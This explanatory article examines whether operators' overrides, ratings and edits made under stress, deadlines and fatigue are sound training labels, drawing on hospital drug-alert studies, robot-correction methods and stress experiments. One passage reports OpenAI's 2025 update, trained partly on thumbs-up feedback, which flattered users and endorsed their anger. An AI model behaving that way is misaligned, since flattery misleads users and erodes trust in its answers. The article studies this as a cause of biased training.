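# Feedback from operators under stress and time pressure as training data for AI systems

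## How operators' actions become training data

Operational feedback consists of the approvals, rejections, ratings, corrections and overrides that software logs as people work with an AI system's output. Developers can train the next version of the system on these logs. An operator here is anyone who supervises, uses or backs up an automated system during real work, such as a nurse beside a monitor or a technician watching a robot arm. An override is an operator's decision to go against or dismiss the system's recommendation. Operators often decide in seconds, and often at the end of a long shift, which raises doubt about how much a system should learn from their decisions.

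### From a click to a model

For example, a doctor orders ibuprofen for a hospital patient whose record lists a pregnancy. Ibuprofen is one of the NSAIDs, a class of painkillers that can harm a fetus, so the ordering software shows a warning. The doctor clicks to override it and keeps the order.

*Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) analyzes two years of such clicks on alerts at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. Each alert became one row in a table, with 2,689 facts the hospital had on file before the alert appeared, such as the patient's age, diagnoses and lab results, and one outcome: "accepted" if the doctor removed the painkiller, "not accepted" if the doctor kept it. That outcome is the label, a recorded human judgment that a learning system treats as the right answer for one example.

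Five different button choices counted as "not accepted", including cancelling the warning, taking no action, and accepting the advisory without acting on it. So a doctor who disagreed with the warning gets the same label as one who never read it. Even a doctor who follows the advice can get this label. According to *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, one of the most common reasons doctors enter when they override a drug-interaction warning is "will monitor as recommended".

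Clinicians accepted 12.3% of the 2,991,823 warnings in the Vanderbilt data. The best model predicted their responses well, ranking a random accepted warning above a random dismissed one about 92% of the time. Liu and colleagues then extracted if-then rules from their models and used them to propose changes to the alerts. One rule was that staff seldom accept the pregnancy warning on the postpartum ward, where the patients have already given birth. Switching the warning off there is sensible, and the hospital had already done so in August 2020. The same procedure also produced a proposal to silence a critical warning about suicidal patients for staff who log in under one psychiatric consultation department, because the log showed a similar pattern of low acceptance. Clinicians called that proposal wrong and thought the staff might need retraining.

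At Vanderbilt, people reviewed proposals drawn from the labels before any reached the live system, and they confirmed 96 of 1,727 as helpful. *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) describes a more direct design. It trained a model on 6,453 prescriptions from a Taiwanese hospital, with the doctor's identity among the inputs, and proposed that the software withhold any warning that doctor would probably reject, or show it without interrupting. Retraining such a model on its own logs would create a feedback loop, because past dismissals would lead the software to withhold warnings, and a warning that never appears collects no new label (the problem of selective labels). The design was still a proposal. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies and found two systems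 in hospital use, but neither of the two that predicted doctors' responses was among them.

### Three routes from feedback to behaviour

The Taiwanese model is a classifier that predicts operators' decisions. It is scored on how often it agrees with them, so a model with a perfect score would also reproduce their mistakes. An earlier model by the Vanderbilt group could have hidden 54.1% of medication warnings while losing only 430 (0.9%) of the warnings that clinicians had accepted. But if a hurried doctor wrongly dismissed a warning, hiding that warning counts as a success.

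Imitation methods train a robot on the operator's corrections. When a robot arm fumbles, the person watching takes the controls, and the software stores the situation together with the person's action. Training then makes the robot more likely to take that action in that situation. Some methods use the takeover itself as a training signal. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes two of them: Sirius, which also treats a takeover as evidence of how far the human trusts the robot, and RLIF, which treats the start of a takeover as a penalty and so doesn't have to assume that the correction was good.

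That caution seems justified. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, had eight people supervise a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks. The quality of the robot's action at a given instant hardly distinguished the moments when people stepped in from the moments when they did not. They stepped in after progress had stalled for a while, and their corrections were worse than both ordinary demonstrations and the actions of a trained reference system. A log of takeovers therefore tends to mark a point some way after the trouble began. It may not even contain a purely human action. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) models an operator who nudges the robot without taking over completely, so that the recorded action is

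a = (1 − α) · a_robot + α · a_human, with α between 0 and 1.

At α = 0.3, the "human correction" in the log is 70% the robot's own choice.

A reward model learns from ratings or comparisons. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues describe the usual cycle in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*. The system produces some behaviour, software selects examples of it, people judge them, and developers fit a model that scores new behaviour as those people would. Further training then steers the system towards high scores. When fitting the model, developers often assume that people prefer output A to output B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. If raters pick A 73% of the time, A scores about one unit higher than B. The raters' haste can change that percentage, and therefore the scores,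 just as the quality of A can. Training the system towards high scores can then amplify a small bias in the ratings.

Some developers skip the reward model and turn users' actions directly into rewards. Cursor, a code editor, suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses Tab to accept. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* gives a simplified version of the scheme, in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which equals p − 0.25, so the model does best by showing nothing whenever p is below 25%. The model trained with the full scheme made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. The rewards also depend on what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent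 Deployment* describes a similar open-source system in which the editor reports a rejection if the programmer has not pressed Tab within ten seconds. Looking away to answer the phone can therefore count as rejecting a suggestion.

A single action can provide training data for more than one of these methods. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) study how users rewrite drafts produced by a language model. Developers can train the model to imitate the rewrite, treat the rewrite as preferred to the draft, or train the model to reduce the amount of rewriting needed.

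### Why developers want this feedback

Developers train on operators' actions mostly because this data is cheap and plentiful. Hired annotators cost money, whereas edits and clicks come from work that people are doing anyway. In a hospital or a security centre, those people are also experts, whose time a developer could hardly afford to buy for labelling. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, add that feedback after release can be representative because it concerns the cases the system actually encounters. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, train Cursor's coding agent on real users' responses because users are harder to simulate than computers, and they can release a new version as often as every five hours.

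Misra and colleagues argue that we can assume users' edits are reasonably good because users have a stake in solving their own problem. That is plausible for someone polishing an email, but less so for a doctor with eleven patients waiting, whose immediate stake is in getting the order through, which overriding the warning does. Their experiments used simulated users, so they can't show whether the assumption holds for real ones. *Learning on the Job* (2026) shows how an agent can learn from a single right-or-wrong verdict after each task, but it takes those verdicts from the known correct answer and treats the noisiness of real feedback as a separate question.

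Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran a virtual-reality experiment in which people shared a space with a moving robot. Feedback that participants volunteered tracked their sense of safety more closely than feedback the system requested. Operators often override a system without being asked, but they click an approval prompt only when the system presents one.

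### Random and systematic error

Averaging many labels reduces random errors. Systematic errors push labels in the same direction, so collecting more labels of the same kind does not remove them. For example, suppose eleven people judge whether an item is acceptable, and each independently errs 30% of the time. The majority is right about 92% of the time, compared with 70% for one person. If the same pressure makes each of them err 60% of the time on this item, the majority is right only about 25% of the time, compared with 40% for one person. Increasing the number of people to 101 lowers the majority's accuracy to about 2%.

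An average error rate can hide this. Suppose operators are under no pressure on half the items and make no mistakes there, but each of them is wrong 60% of the time on the other half. Each person's overall error rate is 30%, the same as in the harmless case, but the majority of eleven is right on only about 62% of the items, and adding voters lowers that figure towards 50%. A developer can't tell whether averaging will help without knowing whether the mistakes are concentrated on the same items.

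OpenAI encountered a bias of this sort in April 2025, with ordinary users and no emergency. It had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT, among other changes, and the updated model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, partly because users in a small trial liked it. It began withdrawing the update within days. A check that relies on the same kind of approval as the training is poorly suited to detecting this bias.

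### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates two ways an operator can get worse at picking out the warnings that matter. One is a change in sensitivity, which is how well the operator tells warnings that matter from those that do not. The other is a change in the criterion, which is how ready the operator is to act on a warning. Researchers measure both by counting hits (acting on a warning that matters) and false alarms (acting on one that does not). The figures below are invented for illustration.

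| Operator | Hits per 100 warnings that matter | False alarms per 100 that do not | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 84 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Worse at telling them apart | 69 | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| Equally able, more reluctant to act | 50 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a distance along a bell curve.

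The operator with lower sensitivity errs 31% of the time on both kinds of warning, so a majority vote among several such operators corrects most of the errors, provided that they err independently. The reluctant operator is a harder problem, partly because reluctance can improve the usual statistics. Suppose 50 of 1,000 warnings are important. The rested operator judges 840 of the 1,000 correctly and misses 8 of the important ones. The reluctant operator judges 956 correctly but misses 25 of the important ones. If the criterion shifts a little further toward dismissing warnings, most operators will dismiss a typical important warning, and adding voters will then make the labels worse, as in the 60% example.

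### Stress, time pressure, fatigue and alert overload

Stress and time pressure have different causes and call for different remedies, though people often treat them as the same thing. Stress is a person's physical and mental response to a demand that seems threatening or too great to cope with. Time pressure is a feature of the task, and occurs when the operator has less time than the judgment would otherwise take. Either can occur without the other, as when a practised operator stays calm in a hurry or someone with all afternoon to decide is frightened.

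Fatigue is a decline in a person's capacity after long effort or too little sleep. Kaufmann and colleagues expect it to make labels less consistent, so more of them would be needed. They add that if everyone sees the items in the same order, the later ones get systematically worse labels. They also list habits from survey research that skew answers in a particular direction, such as tending to agree or choosing the same answer whatever the question. When they wrote, they knew of no study that had measured the bias from fatigue in this kind of training.

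Alert overload is a property of the stream of warnings. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* uses the term alert burden, for alerts whose volume, timing or repetition outweighs their value to the decision. Alert fatigue is the effect on the person. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* quotes a definition of it as "declining physician responsiveness to a particular type of alert" after repeated exposure. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* adds a mechanism: when there are too many alerts, clinicians move from deliberate judgment to quick rules of thumb. Sleep may cure ordinary fatigue, but it doesn't change the stream of alerts that causes alert fatigue. A high override rate doesn't prove that clinicians are fatigued, since many overrides are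 justified responses to poor warnings.

All four could plausibly make judgments more erratic. They could also make people press whichever button ends the interruption soonest. Depending on the software's design, that may be "override", as for the doctor, or "approve", as for a programmer whose AI agent is waiting for permission. If pressure only makes judgments more erratic, developers can compensate by collecting more labels, but if it pushes judgments in one direction, more labels only make the system more confident in the wrong answer. So the question for each real setting is whether pressure adds noise or bias.

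## Laboratory experiments on stress, deadlines and fatigue

Researchers can rarely tell from operators' logs whether pressure adds noise or bias, because nobody knows the right answer for most entries. Experimenters can avoid this difficulty by setting problems with known answers. In *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity*, Doroc, Yadav and Murawski did so at the University of Melbourne, where 42 people solved the same kind of problem on a stressful day and a calm one.

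### The Melbourne packing experiment

The participants, mostly students, came to the laboratory twice, on average four days apart. The stressful session began with the Trier Social Stress Test, a standard way of inducing stress that resembles a job interview. Participants had five minutes to prepare a speech pitching themselves for their dream job. They then gave up their notes and delivered the speech to two supposed experts in lab coats. According to Doroc's *Stressed and rushed?* (2026), the experts filmed the speech and never smiled, nodded or answered a question. Participants then spent five minutes counting down from 2,047 in steps of 17, starting again after every mistake. In the calm session, the same people talked about their hobbies with nobody watching, then counted up from zero in steps of 15.

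After either opening, participants spent about an hour on 72 packing problems. Each problem showed eight items with weights and dollar values, a weight limit and a target value. Participants had up to 40 seconds to work out whether any combination of items reached the target without exceeding the limit, and then three seconds to click yes or no. They couldn't move or mark anything on the screen, so they had to keep track of combinations in their heads. Each correct answer earned A$0.70.

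In one of the problems the limit is 80 kg and the target is $158. The items weighing 7, 8, 9, 21 and 30 kg come to 75 kg and $165, so the answer is yes. No permitted load is worth more, and this one exceeds the target by only $7, about 3% of the value of all eight items. A gap that small makes the problem hard, whereas the gap in the easy problems was about 10%. Half the problems were hard, and yes was the right answer to half of them.

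The main results concern 27 participants whose cortisol, a stress hormone, clearly rose after the mock interview. They solved about 90% of the easy problems and 69% of the hard ones. When they answered with time to spare, stress lowered their accuracy by about one percentage point, which could easily be chance. But they used all 40 seconds on 36% of the problems, and on those stress lowered accuracy by 5.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 10.4). Almost all of this loss was on problems where the right answer was yes.

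| Session and time used | Right when the answer was yes | Right when the answer was no | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, time to spare | 82% | 87% | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Calm, all 40 seconds used | 73% | 76% | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Stressed, time to spare | 84% | 82% | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Stressed, all 40 seconds used | 57% | 79% | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The percentages come from Doroc and colleagues. The last two columns give d′ and c, calculated from those percentages with a correct yes as a hit and a mistaken yes as a false alarm. The d′ and c values are approximate because they are based on everyone's pooled answers.

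Doroc describes accuracy on problems whose correct answer was yes as plummeting from 83% to 57% under stress and time pressure. The 83% is for participants who had time to spare, so the drop includes the effect of running out of time. Calm participants who ran out of time were right on 73% of these problems, which leaves 16 points attributable to stress.

### Noise and bias in the packing answers

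In the calm session, running out of time seemed to add noise to participants' answers. Accuracy fell by 9 points on yes problems and 11 on no problems, sensitivity dropped from 2.0 to 1.3, and the criterion hardly moved. Among participants who ran out of time, stressed ones did much worse on yes problems than calm ones and slightly better on no problems. Extra noise alone would have lowered accuracy on both. Stress had shifted the criterion, making people more inclined to answer no, and had also reduced sensitivity from 1.3 to 1.0.

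These two effects reduce the accuracy of majority-vote labels by different amounts. If eleven equally accurate people vote on each problem and their errors are independent, the majority is right on 95% of the yes problems when the voters are calm but hurried. When they are stressed and hurried, it is right on 68% of the yes problems, though still on more than 98% of the no problems. The 68% figure assumes that each voter is right on 57% of the yes problems, which is an average over easy and hard ones. If accuracy was about 20 points lower on hard problems than on easy ones, as it usually is, stressed and hurried people were right on only about half of the hard yes problems, and adding voters would not help there.

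Doroc and colleagues offer two explanations for why people leaned towards no. Stress may make people more pessimistic about whether a solution exists, or time pressure may push them towards a simple rule, such as answering no whenever they haven't found a solution. The second explanation matters more for operational feedback, because many jobs have an answer that means "I looked and found nothing". A doctor who finds no reason in the chart to heed a warning dismisses it, and a programmer who finds nothing dangerous in an AI agent's command approves it. If the simple rule explains the lean, pressure would produce too many such dismissals and approvals, but nobody has tested that prediction with this task.

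Eye tracking suggested that, under stress and time pressure, participants looked at more of the items during their search but for less time at each visit. Doroc and colleagues call this finding tentative. They could use eye data from only 30 participants, the results were sensitive to which session came first, and the difference in viewing time disappeared in a fuller statistical model.

The finding about time pressure is also tentative. Doroc and colleagues decided to study the combination only after noticing, during the analysis, how often people had run out of time. They did not assign anyone to be hurried. Everyone had the same 40 seconds, so the "hurried" answers are those where a particular person was slow on a particular problem. That makes them a self-selected set, although their mix of easy, hard, yes and no problems did not differ significantly between the two sessions. The researchers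 also tested only 27 people and did not register their analyses in advance. Doroc says that follow-up studies are under way to replicate the result.

The paper's title says that stress impairs decisions, while Doroc's summary is that stress alone had little or no effect. Both descriptions fit the data. Averaged over all problems, a rise in cortisol of one standard deviation was associated with a loss of 1.7 points of accuracy. The loss was 4.5 points when people ran out of time and a statistically insignificant 0.7 when they didn't. The average effect is also fragile. In an earlier report of the same experiment, *Acute stress impairs performance in a computationally hard cognitive task* (Doroc, Yadav and Murawski, 2024), which has no analysis of time pressure, the link between cortisol and accuracy across all participants fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.069).

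The rise in cortisol was essentially uncorrelated with the sweat response that wearable sensors measure and with participants' reports of negative emotion. It correlated only weakly (0.11) with how stressed they said they felt during the task. A wristband that measures sweat could therefore mark a different set of labels as coming from stressed operators than a saliva test for cortisol would.

### Stress without a deadline

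Several larger experiments have also found that acute stress alone changes decisions very little. Most are economics experiments on choices about money.

Parslow and Rose (2022), in *Stress and risk*, put half of 194 people through a group version of the mock interview. Everyone then made 20 choices between a safer and a riskier coin toss, arranged in lists so that the riskier toss became steadily more attractive down each list. A consistent person switches to the riskier toss once and never switches back, so the number of switches back measures random error without assuming how cautious a person ought to be. Stressed participants switched back 1.63 times on average, out of a possible ten, and unstressed participants 1.99 times. Stressed participants chose the safer toss 13.2 times on average, and unstressed participants 12.7 times. Neither difference was statistically significant, so stress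 had no measurable effect on random error or on caution. A Bayesian test favoured the hypothesis that stress adds no error over the hypothesis that it does by about 13 to one.

Parslow and Rose also explain how random error can look like bias. Suppose two people have identical preferences and would both take the safer toss 7 times out of 20, but one of them sometimes clicks the wrong button. That person has more riskier choices to get wrong than safer ones, so the slips add more safe choices than they remove and make the person look more cautious. The same arithmetic applies to a log of warnings. If 50 of 1,000 warnings matter and an operator errs on a random 10% of each kind, the operator acts on 45 of the important ones and 95 of the others. A perfect operator would act 50 times, so someone who acts 140 times looks too ready to act, even though the error rate is the same for both kinds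 of warning. A change in the rate of overrides therefore can't show that an operator's criterion has shifted unless somebody knows the right answers to at least a sample of the cases.

Other teams also obtained null results. Veszteg, Yamakawa and colleagues (2021), in *Acute stress does not affect economic behavior in the experimental laboratory*, compared stressed and unstressed students among 192 volunteers in Tokyo and found no significant difference in reasoning, strategic thinking, risk-taking, generosity, cooperation or spite. Sokol-Hessner, Raio and colleagues (2016) stressed people by having them hold a hand in ice-cold water, and saw no effect on risky choices about money among 120 participants. Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues (2024), in *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, pooled 11 experiments on whether stress makes people choose a smaller sum now over a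 larger one later. The average effect was −0.18 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.57 to 0.20. An earlier meta-analysis found that stress makes people markedly more impatient, but it combined such experiments with questionnaires about how stressful people's lives were.

Studies disagree about how stress affects decisions. *Trait Anxiety Leads to “Better” Performance?* reports that stressed participants neglected long-term rewards in a task with uncertain outcomes. In contrast, *Exposure to acute stress enhances decision-making competence* (Shields, Lam and colleagues, 2016) reports that stress improved decision-making. Some effects appear in only one sex, but they don't replicate reliably. One analysis in Tokyo suggested that stress made men more willing to take risks, while Parslow and Rose found no change in men and somewhat more caution in women. Such inconsistent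 subgroup effects may well be due to chance.

The null results are limited evidence about operators because they concern preferences, such as wanting €20 today, which can't be mistaken in the way a doctor's judgment about a warning can. The money tasks are also abstract, and *No Effects of Psychosocial Stress on Intertemporal Choice* acknowledges that a more tempting task might reveal impulsive behaviour that an abstract one misses. These experiments give good reason to doubt that stress pushes every decision in one fixed direction, but they are weaker evidence about judgments that require someone to hold several facts in mind at once.

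### What a deadline takes away

Those judgments depend on working memory, the small store of information people hold in mind while they use it. The evidence for harm from stress is firmest here. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (2016), a meta-analysis, found that stress impairs working memory and the ability to switch flexibly between ways of thinking. Its results on inhibition, the ability to hold back a response, were mixed. *Acute Stress and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports an experiment in which people made choices under stress. Stress impaired their use of sophisticated strategies that need working memory, but left simpler strategies intact.

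That could reconcile the packing experiment with the null results. A stressed person with a slightly worse working memory can compensate by taking longer. In Melbourne, people with higher cortisol did take longer, and they ran out of time more often. Under a deadline, the person doesn't have that extra time and has to answer before finishing the search. On this account, stress has little effect on a nurse who can check the chart again, but a larger effect on one who must decide before the alarm escalates.

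Doroc and colleagues expected stress to harm performance most on the hardest problems, as it should if it uses up a limited mental resource, but their evidence was mixed. Among the 27 participants whose cortisol rose, performance suffered about as much on easy problems as on hard ones. In the whole sample, the harm was concentrated on hard problems, but only for one of the three measures of stress. The researchers suggest that stress may affect something every problem needs, such as control over one's attention, or that the group of 27 was too small to show the difference.

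Deadlines affect people differently. *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making* (2017) identifies six strategies that managers use to adapt to a lack of time, and reports that some managers regard the pressure as a challenge that improves their decisions. Ordinary long-term stress seems to matter little. *Does perceived chronic stress really impair decision-making capacity?* describes an online experiment in which 355 Americans solved packing problems. Those who reported more long-term stress, within the normal range, did no worse than the others. A stressful job is therefore a poor reason to distrust an operator's labels, and a better one is that the operator was under acute stress and ran out of time.

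*Self-Knowledge Dim-Out* reports that stress makes confidence a poorer guide to whether a decision was right. Asking operators to rate their confidence in each label would therefore be less useful under stress, when developers most need those ratings.

### Sleep loss and long sessions

Sleep loss has a large, well-replicated effect, mainly on attention. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables* (Lim and Dinges, 2010) combined 70 articles on people who had gone up to two days without sleep. The biggest effect was on lapses (very late or missing responses) in simple attention tasks, where people press a button when a signal appears. The effect size was −0.78 standard deviations, so the average sleep-deprived person did worse than about 78% of rested people. The effect on reasoning accuracy was only −0.13, and its confidence interval included zero.

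A tired operator may therefore reason nearly as well as usual about the cases that get attention, but miss others. The same operator can respond normally to one alarm and miss an identical one a minute later. In principle these lapses are random error, and a second opinion would correct much of it. But Vanderbilt's labels and RLinf's code editor both count silence as a refusal, so every lapse gets the same label and the error becomes systematic. Developers can easily avoid this by recording "no response" as a separate category.

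The effects of short nights also accumulate. In *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues (2003) restricted volunteers' sleep for two weeks. Those who spent six hours or less in bed each night developed performance deficits as large as those of people kept awake for one or two whole nights. Their ratings of their own sleepiness rose much less, and they seemed largely unaware of how far their performance had fallen. Asking operators to tick a box when they are tired would therefore miss many whose performance is impaired.

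Attention to rare events also declines over long sessions, even in people who have slept well. Norman Mackworth showed this in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), a study prompted by wartime radar operators who missed submarines. His participants watched a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump. They caught about 84% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 74% in the second, with little further decline after that.

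Time on task can also move the criterion, as in a small example from the Melbourne data. Over the hour of packing problems, people ran out of time less often, but their odds of answering yes fell by about 10% for roughly every 21 problems. Accuracy held steady, so checking it alone would have missed this shift.

*Time of Day and the Decision to Prescribe Antibiotics* (Linder, Doctor and colleagues, 2014) examined more than 21,000 clinic visits for coughs, colds and similar infections, many of which antibiotics do not help. The odds that a clinician prescribed antibiotics were 26% higher in the fourth hour of a session than in the first. Fatigue is not the only possible cause, because patients who come late in a session may differ from those who come early. But prescribing is often quicker than explaining why a drug would be useless, and one would expect tired clinicians to choose the quicker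 option more often. A model trained on those prescriptions would learn this tendency as well as the clinicians' medical judgement.

### Fast decisions by experienced people

Nearly all the experiments on stress used students or other volunteers on unfamiliar tasks. The Melbourne participants had eight practice problems before they began. An intensive-care nurse may have twenty years of practice. There is a serious case that people with that much experience decide well at speed because they make decisions in a different way from the students.

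The psychologist Gary Klein made that case from interviews with fire commanders. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1986), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco asked 26 commanders, with an average of 23 years' experience, how they had made decisions at difficult fires. The commanders seldom compared two or more options, though the researchers had expected them to, and many denied making decisions at all. Klein explained this with his model of recognition-primed decisions, in which the commander recognises the situation as a familiar type and so knows the usual course of action and what to expect next. The commander then imagines carrying out that action in the present circumstances and does it if it would work. Otherwise, the commander adjusts it or moves on to the next action that comes to mind.

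Recognition uses little working memory because the operator considers only one option at a time. If stress mostly impairs strategies that need working memory, it should impair recognition less than it did the students' search for combinations. A quick answer also isn't necessarily a careless one, so a developer who discards every judgment made in under three seconds may be throwing away the best labels in the log. Psychologists' mathematical models of how people trade speed for accuracy can help distinguish careless answers from those that are merely quick.

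People can also recognize a situation without knowing how they did it. In Klein's best-known case, a lieutenant ordered the crew out of a house moments before the living-room floor collapsed into a burning basement. The lieutenant did not know there was a basement, but the room was too hot and the fire too quiet for the small kitchen fire it seemed to be, and something felt wrong. If the lieutenant had been overriding software that required a reason, the reason in the log would have been blank or made up.

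### When to trust a quick judgment

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting the errors of confident experts, so he had reason to disagree with Klein. The two worked together for several years to find out where they differed, and published the result as *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree* (2009). They agreed that skilled intuition is recognition, and that two conditions must hold before anyone can acquire it.

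The first condition for skilled intuition is a regular environment, in which observable cues have a stable relationship to what happens next. The environment can still be uncertain, as in poker, where chance plays a large part but the odds stay the same. The second condition is a chance to learn those regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Kahneman and Klein accept that firefighters and experienced nurses can meet both conditions. They doubt that stock pickers or long-range political forecasters ever do, however experienced they are. They also warn that confidence is no evidence that the conditions hold, because people become confident in irregular environments too.

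People can learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a hospital physician who seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid. The physician felt each patient's tongue before making a prediction, without washing hands between patients, and so spread the disease. Each new case seemed to confirm the physician's skill. A model that hides the warnings doctors tend to dismiss could similarly make their mistakes seem correct.

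The jobs that produce operational feedback differ a great deal in how quickly and reliably people learn whether their decisions were right. A person who takes over from a fumbling robot arm sees a dropped cup hit the floor within a second, and soon gets another attempt. An anaesthetist who responds to a falling oxygen reading also sees the result almost at once. A doctor who overrides a drug warning learns much less from the outcome, because most overrides lead to no visible harm whether or not they were wise, and a patient who is harmed may turn up weeks later in front of a different doctor. A security analyst who dismisses a real intrusion may hear about it months later or never. A programmer who approves an AI agent's command finds out in a minute if it breaks the build, but not if it opens a security hole. Someone paid to rate a language model's answers may never learn which were true.

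A job title is therefore not enough to show whose quick judgments deserve trust. Kahneman and Klein point out that most professionals are expert at some of their tasks and not at others. A doctor who recognises a deteriorating patient at a glance may have no special skill at judging a rare interaction between two drugs, perhaps because the doctor has never seen one cause harm. For each kind of label, a developer would have to ask how soon and how often the person who gave it learns of their mistakes.

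The feedback operators get also depends on what they decide. An operator who takes over from a self-driving car rarely finds out whether the car would have coped, and one who follows a recommendation seldom sees what the alternative would have done. This is the selective-labels problem again, with a human learner in place of the model. Because operators get better feedback on some mistakes than on others, their intuitions can drift towards the mistakes they don't see.

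An AI system changes whenever its developers retrain it, which for Cursor's coding agent can be several times a day. Klein's firefighters did not have this difficulty, since fires burn much as they did twenty years ago. The code itself may be as regular as ever, so a programmer's skill at spotting bugs stays useful. But judging when to trust the agent depends on how the current version behaves, and the programmer may have had only an afternoon to learn that.

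## Drug warnings in hospitals and models trained on overrides

A doctor who dismisses a drug warning rarely learns whether that was a mistake. Researchers can often find out by reading the patient's chart afterwards, and have reviewed samples of overrides this way since the early 2000s. With their results, we can compare what doctors clicked with what reviewers thought they should have done.

### What an override records

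*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes prescribing software with about 5,000 rules on drug interactions, used by primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. When a doctor ordered a drug, the software compared it with the drugs already on the patient's list and showed a warning if a rule covered the pair. For a life-threatening pair, the doctor had to stop one of the drugs before going on. For the mildest interactions, the software showed a note that did not interrupt the doctor. For pairs in between, which were likely to cause serious injury, the doctor could either cancel the order or override the warning and pick a reason from a short menu. These are the choices that can serve as labels.

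Override rates depend on the hospital and the kind of warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* covers studies with average rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. More recent figures are no lower. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) examined pop-ups at the Mayo Clinic in 2023, excluding those for drug interactions and allergies. Eleven of about 1,500 pop-ups produced nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode those eleven about 95% of the time and the rest about 75%.

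Part of the spread comes from how researchers define an override. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, reviewed 382 warnings from the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul. The software there displays a line of text and requires no response, so the log records an override if the order stays the same and an acceptance if it changes. But doctors often removed an order and then re-entered the same prescription within 48 hours, so at least 155 of the 182 logged acceptances were really overrides.

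Correcting this error makes the doctors look much better at telling relevant warnings from irrelevant ones. Reviewers considered only 28 of the 382 warnings relevant to the patient. According to the log, doctors accepted 50% of the relevant warnings and 47% of the irrelevant ones. If re-entered prescriptions count as overrides, those figures fall to 46% and about 2%. The corrected rates give a sensitivity of about 1.9 and a criterion of about 1, almost the same as for the able but reluctant operator in the invented example at the start. These estimates are rough because only 28 warnings were relevant, the researchers chose 20 kinds of warning that doctors often override, and the reviewers agreed only moderately on whether a warning was relevant and less on whether the doctor had responded well.

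The doctors' reluctance is reasonable given the warnings they get. If a share p of warnings is relevant, a person who wants to be right as often as possible should set the criterion at ln((1 − p)/p)/d′. With 7% relevant and a sensitivity of 1.9, the criterion is about 1.3, so by this standard the Seoul doctors heeded warnings slightly too readily. The standard gives a missed danger and a needless change of prescription equal weight, which no hospital would accept. Still, it shows that careful people will be strongly inclined to dismiss warnings when most are irrelevant, and a model trained on their responses will learn the same tendency.

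### How many overrides are mistakes

The Harvard-affiliated practices had better warnings than most, because a committee had already removed many false alarms. Their doctors received 24,849 drug interaction warnings over three years and accepted 40% of them. Slight and colleagues reviewed 496 of the overrides and judged 68.2% appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to dangers such as a sharp fall in blood pressure (45 cases) or serotonin syndrome, a sometimes fatal reaction to drugs that raise serotonin levels (34 cases).

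Overrides can be right or wrong, and the share that are right varies with the type of warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts* reports that reviewers endorsed between 29.4% and 100% of overrides, depending on the study. For drug allergy warnings the range was 63% to 100%, which suggests that clinicians are right to dismiss most of them. For drug interaction warnings it was 0% to 95%.

The reason a doctor selects adds some information, though it isn't always reliable. The counts below come from Slight and colleagues.

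| Reason selected | Overrides | Reviewers passed as appropriate | Chart then supported the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 218 | 121 | 43 of 121 (36%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 84 | 35 | 21 of 35 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | 78 | 78 | 63 of 78 (81%) |
| Other, with no explanation typed | 80 | 80 | 70 of 80 (88%) |

Most doctors who overrode a warning by saying they would monitor the patient did not do so. Some may never have intended to, since that option was first on the menu and therefore the quickest to choose. Doctors who typed no explanation usually did have a reason that reviewers could find in the notes, most often that the patient had taken both drugs before.

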